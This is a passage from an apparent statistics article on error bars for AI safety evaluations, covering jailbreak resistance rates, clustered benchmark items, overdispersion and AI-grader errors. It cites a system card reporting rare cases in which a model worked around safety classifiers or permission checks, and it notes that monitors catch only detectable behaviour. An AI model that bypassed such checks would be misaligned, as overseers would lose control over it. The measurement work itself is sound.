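The normal curve did worse because its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the extremes. But even the better method's forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value only 72% of the time, so a band extending tenfold in each direction would fall well short of 95% coverage. Jones and colleagues don't provide uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

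Angell and colleagues use the observed distribution of harm probabilities instead of extending a line. If F is the share of tested prompts with a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. Their forecasts from 2,317 tested prompts were accurate for 5,408 new ones. However, both sets came from a random split of rewordings of the same 309 requests, so nearly every new prompt was a variant of one they had already tested.

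The formula also has the same problem with zeros as the Wald interval. If no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero. By the rule of three, up to 3/2,317 of prompts could still exceed the threshold. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one such prompt among 5,408 independent new ones would be 99.9%.

### Harm rates in system cards

AI companies publish safety results for new models in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the share of attacks refused on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attempt to bypass safety training. Its description of the main benchmarks for safe responses mentions no intervals. OpenAI warns that these benchmarks use deliberately difficult conversations and that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so an interval around such a rate wouldn't represent ordinary traffic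 either.

The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The uncertainty depends on how many attacks there were. Here are the 95% intervals for two possible counts, treating the attacks as independent:

| Successful attacks | Exact interval | Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | −0.010% to 0.030% |
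| 10 in 100,000 | 0.005% to 0.018% | 0.004% to 0.016% |

Both results round to 99.99% resistance, but the exact upper limit is three times higher in the first case. Reporting the two counts would let readers calculate the interval themselves.

Comparisons between models also depend on the raw counts. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the counts were 5 and 10, two equally safe models would show a difference at least this large in Astra's favor 15% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 40, they would do so less than 1% of the time.

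Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use. The summary gives their rate as "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", without a count or an interval, though it mentions error bars when comparing two models' factual accuracy. If monitoring had found ten such cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit would fall below 0.01% only if about 170,000 or more completions had been monitored. The limit would apply only to behavior that the monitors can detect.

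## What if the items, answers or runs are not independent?

If items, answers or runs are not independent, the error bar is usually too narrow, often by much more than skewness could explain. On one reading benchmark, treating related questions as independent gives a nominal 95% interval that covers the true score about 48% of the time. A gamma curve with the same variance would do little better, because that variance is too small. Dependence can also change the shape of the distribution. If every item shares one uncertain failure rate, the number of failures can look gamma-distributed however many items there are.

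### Grouped items

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage tends to fail all the questions about it. Suppose items come in groups of m, each score has variance σ², and two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

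Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective number of items. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 10.9 for groups of 100.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. For each group, the evaluator adds up the differences between the item scores and the overall average, then squares the sum. The variance of the score is the total of these squares divided by n². If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their differences add up instead of canceling, which makes the variance larger.

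Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has school mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios, assuming that the clustered standard error is accurate and the score is roughly normal:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective items | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
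|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 93% |

The ratio for MGSM implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two versions of the same problem. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage and a correlation of about 0.09, so grouping hardly matters there.

These corrections are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the passages are fixed, and separate answers to fixed questions are independent, so the evaluator doesn't need to adjust for groups. Grouping also has almost no effect if the groups rarely contain more than one item. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt changed the standard errors there by less than 0.1% in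 99% of model comparisons, because users rarely submit identical prompts.

Related items are not always labeled as a group. For example, developers of adversarial tests often write many variants of one successful attack. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped such prompts by text similarity in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. However, they tested only two small, older models, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results.

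Their corrected intervals are sometimes narrower than the ordinary ones. For one set of attacks, the interval for the success rate shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. They ran each prompt 25 times, which let them estimate each group's success rate precisely, but their interval leaves out the uncertainty about which groups the benchmark contains. It describes the average over these groups, weighted equally, and gives little information about new kinds of attack.

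### Too few groups

A clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few groups, because it estimates the variance from only one total per group. It is also too small on average, because the formula measures differences from the sample's own average. Even with equal group sizes and normally distributed group averages, the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 85% of the time with five groups and 90% with ten.

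Rare failures make this worse. Suppose a model fails every item in 10% of groups and passes every item in the rest. A random sample of ten groups has a 35% chance of containing no failures, however many items each group has. When that happens, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items. They drew an overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each group's accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). They drew d from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the correlation within groups, 1/(1 + d), averages about 0.6. This is a harsher test than MGSM or RACE-H. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had correct coverage in small samples.

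Only one method did, a Bayesian interval based on the same grouped model that generated the data. This gave it an advantage, but it still performed well when Bowyer and colleagues drew the overall accuracies from other distributions.

A simpler remedy is to put the effective number of items into an interval that handles rare failures well, such as Wilson's. Anglin also corrects for the number of groups by multiplying the effective number by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For example, if 20 people each write 30 texts and the correlation between texts by the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9 and the 600 texts have an effective number of 154. The correction for having only 20 people reduces it to 135.

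In Anglin's simulation of this case, a classifier's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. The Agresti–Coull interval had 93.0% coverage with the effective number alone and 94.7% with both corrections. A bootstrap that resampled whole people had only 91.7% coverage, even with one made-up person added to keep it from collapsing.

An effective number of items corrects the variance but not all of the skewness. If group failure rates have a beta distribution, the count's skewness exceeds that of a binomial with the effective number of items by a factor of

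[1 + (2m − 1)ρ] / [(1 + ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)].

With the group size and correlation from MGSM, the factor is 1.4. It stays below 2 for any group size, so the effective number is still a useful approximation unless failures are rare.

### Repeated answers and the beta-binomial

Several answers to one item also form a group. The correlation between them, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. Mustahsan and colleagues report it as the intraclass correlation. By the design-effect formula, K answers to one item estimate the mean score as precisely as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers to different items. That number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large K is.

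A common model for such data is the beta-binomial distribution. It draws a pass probability from a beta distribution and then counts the passes in K independent attempts. If the average pass probability is p, the count has variance

Kp(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ],

which is the binomial variance times the design effect. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion.

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, looked for overdispersion that remains after accounting for each AI agent's ability and each task's difficulty. They used the AIME 2025 exam and Toolathlon, which tests agents on long tasks with many software tools. A beta-binomial model fitted both much better than a binomial one. The agents' ranking barely changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

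*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 publicly known software vulnerabilities, with four runs per model and setting. The paper predicted the chance of detection from the scanner's strength and the vulnerability's difficulty. It compared statistical models by expected log predictive density, an estimate of the total log probability that a model assigns to results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial scored 155.0 units higher than the binomial, with a standard error of 21.4.

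This is strong evidence against the simple binomial model, but it doesn't show that one run influences the next. If the runs are separate, the number of detections for a given scanner and vulnerability is exactly binomial, with that scanner's own probability of finding that vulnerability. The extra variation could instead come from errors in the predicted probability. For example, some scanners may be unusually good at finding particular bugs, which a single strength score can't represent.

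Two other results from HoF-Bench fit this explanation. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong scanners from weak ones improved the binomial model by 44.6 units. One run from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model, so different models miss partly different vulnerabilities. The automated judge could also make runs agree by consistently rejecting valid reports of the same bug.

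A standard error computed from each item's average score already includes this variation, but an interval from a regression on ability and difficulty needs to be corrected for it unless the regression allows for overdispersion.

### One rate shared by every item

Some influences affect every item. An evaluator may put all the prompts into one template, whose wording makes harmful outputs more or less likely. A developer may test a model from one training run and use the result to describe the training method. In both cases all the items form a single group, and the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ no matter how many items there are.

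Suppose an evaluator sends 4,000 prompts in one template, and the expected number of harmful outputs, averaged over all the templates that the evaluator might have chosen, is 40. For any one template the expected number is Λ, which varies between templates according to a gamma distribution with mean 40 and shape 4. Given Λ, the count is Poisson. Averaged over templates, it has a negative binomial distribution with mean M = 40, shape k = 4 and variance

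M + M²/k = 40 + 400 = 440.

The Poisson noise contributes only 40 of the 440. The central 95% of counts runs from 10 to 90, compared with 28 to 53 if every template had the same rate. Adding prompts barely helps:

| Prompts | 95% range of the observed harm rate, shared random rate | Same range, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25% to 2.25% | 0.70% to 1.33% |
| 40,000 | 0.27% to 2.20% | 0.90% to 1.10% |
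| Unlimited | 0.27% to 2.19% | 1% exactly |

We can find the limiting shape from the expectation that defines the cumulants. For a negative binomial count N,

E[e^(tN)] = [1 − (M/k)(e^t − 1)]^(−k).

Replacing t with t/M gives the moment generating function of the relative count N/M. As M grows, M(e^(t/M) − 1) approaches t, so the function approaches (1 − t/k)^(−k), the moment generating function of a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape k. With k = 4, the relative standard deviation approaches 50% and the skewness approaches 1. The central limit theorem doesn't make the total normal, because the items are independent only given the rate they share through the template.

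The plain gamma therefore fits this count far better than the normal does. With a mean of 40 and a variance of 440, the gamma has a central 95% range of 10.0 to 90.4, which is almost exactly correct, while the normal has a range of −1 to 81. The count's skewness is 1.00 and its standard deviation divided by its mean is 0.52, so it easily meets Castro and Cuesta's condition for the gamma to be the better approximation.

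However, the limit is a gamma only because the example assumed gamma-distributed rates. If the rates had another distribution, the relative count would approach that distribution instead. We can't tell from one template which distribution is right, or even that the rate varies, because its results look like ordinary independent trials.

The evaluator has to vary whatever the items share. Dividing the same 4,000 prompts equally among ten randomly chosen templates reduces the variance from 440 to 80 and narrows the 95% range to between 24 and 59. If the claim concerns only one template or trained model, the rate is fixed and the ordinary exact interval is correct.

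*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much shared choices matter by scoring pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with three AI judges and five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the target.

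Which shared choice matters most depends on the evaluation. On 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by an estimated 49%, at nine times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, the choice of questions mattered most, and the terms involving prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

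For AI agents, the shared choice can be the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, these intervals did not overlap. After Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

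### Harmful outputs from a few sources

Harmful outputs can arrive in bursts even when the evaluation uses many templates. One jailbreak may work on dozens of requests, or an agent may take several harmful actions after a single bad decision. Suppose the number of distinct sources is Poisson with mean ν, and each source independently produces B harmful outputs. The rth cumulant of the total is then νE[B^r], so its skewness is

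E[B³] / (√ν × E[B²]^1.5).

Here are three cases with 40 expected harmful outputs:

| Expected sources | Outputs per source | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Always 1 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Always 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10 on average, geometric distribution | 27.6 | 1.03 |

Grouping increases both the variance and the skewness. If all sources produce the same number of outputs, the skewness is 1/√ν, which depends only on the number of sources. If some sources produce more outputs than others, the skewness is higher, because a single large source can dominate the total.

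An evaluation might find 40 harmful outputs, ten from each of four jailbreaks. Treating the outputs as independent gives exact 95% limits of 29 and 54 for the expected number. But the evaluator has seen only four independent events, and the exact limits for a count of four are 1.09 and 10.24. Multiplying these by ten gives limits of 11 and 102 for the expected number of harmful outputs.

If the four jailbreaks produced 25, 10, 4 and 1 outputs, an evaluator could use Fay and Feuer's gamma interval, treating each jailbreak as one event weighted by its number of outputs. The limits are about 5 and 155. This is only an approximation, because the method assumes weights known in advance, and an unseen jailbreak could produce more outputs than any in the sample. A safety report should therefore give both the number of distinct sources and the number of harmful outputs.

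### Errors by the grader

Grader errors can move the whole interval away from the true harm rate. Evaluators often use another AI model to decide which outputs are harmful. Let θ be the true harm rate, r the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags (its recall), and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). The expected share of flagged outputs is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

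Suppose the true harm rate is 0.05%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, the grader flags about 45 harmful and 200 harmless ones. The exact 95% interval for the harm rate, based on these 245 flags, is 0.215% to 0.278%, and even its lower limit is more than four times the true rate. A gamma, Wilson or bootstrap interval would be wrong by about as much, and more outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

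*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that uncorrected grading overstates low harm rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel at θ = f/(f + 1 − r), which is about 2% in this example. For rare harms, false positives matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if the harm rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flags are false.

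Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI graders:

θ = (flagged share − f)/(r − f).

This removes the bias if r and f are known, but estimating a small f precisely takes a lot of human work. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged two. The exact interval for f is then 0.02% to 0.72%. In the example with 245 flags, this range is wide enough that the true harm rate could be zero. People would have to check about 200,000 harmless outputs to reduce the standard error of f to 0.01 percentage points.

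Having people check only the 245 flags takes much less work. If they confirm 45 as harmful, the exact interval for the rate of harm that the grader can detect is 0.033% to 0.060%. The evaluator still has to allow for harmful outputs that the grader misses. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known harmful outputs, its recall could be as low as 78%, which raises the upper limit to about 0.077%. This adjustment works only if the known examples resemble the harm that occurs in the evaluation.

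Recall can be far lower than that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader with 20% recall flags nothing in 1,000 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for detectable harm and 1.5% for all harm. Without human labels to measure it, recall could be close to zero, and then finding no flags puts no upper limit on the true rate.

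Asking the same grader again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the graders' error rates from the repeated ratings, without human labels. When they treated the ratings as independent, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the human-labeled value in all 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial model included it in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced set but only 12 of 21 on a harder set. About a quarter to a half of the answers in their samples were correct, so the study doesn't show whether this approach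 works for rare harms.

A grader may also make more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of r and f can then create a false difference, which grows as r − f shrinks. In the example with a true harm rate of 0.05%, suppose a second model is equally safe but its style raises the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. The corrected results would differ by about 0.11 percentage points, about twice either model's true harm rate.
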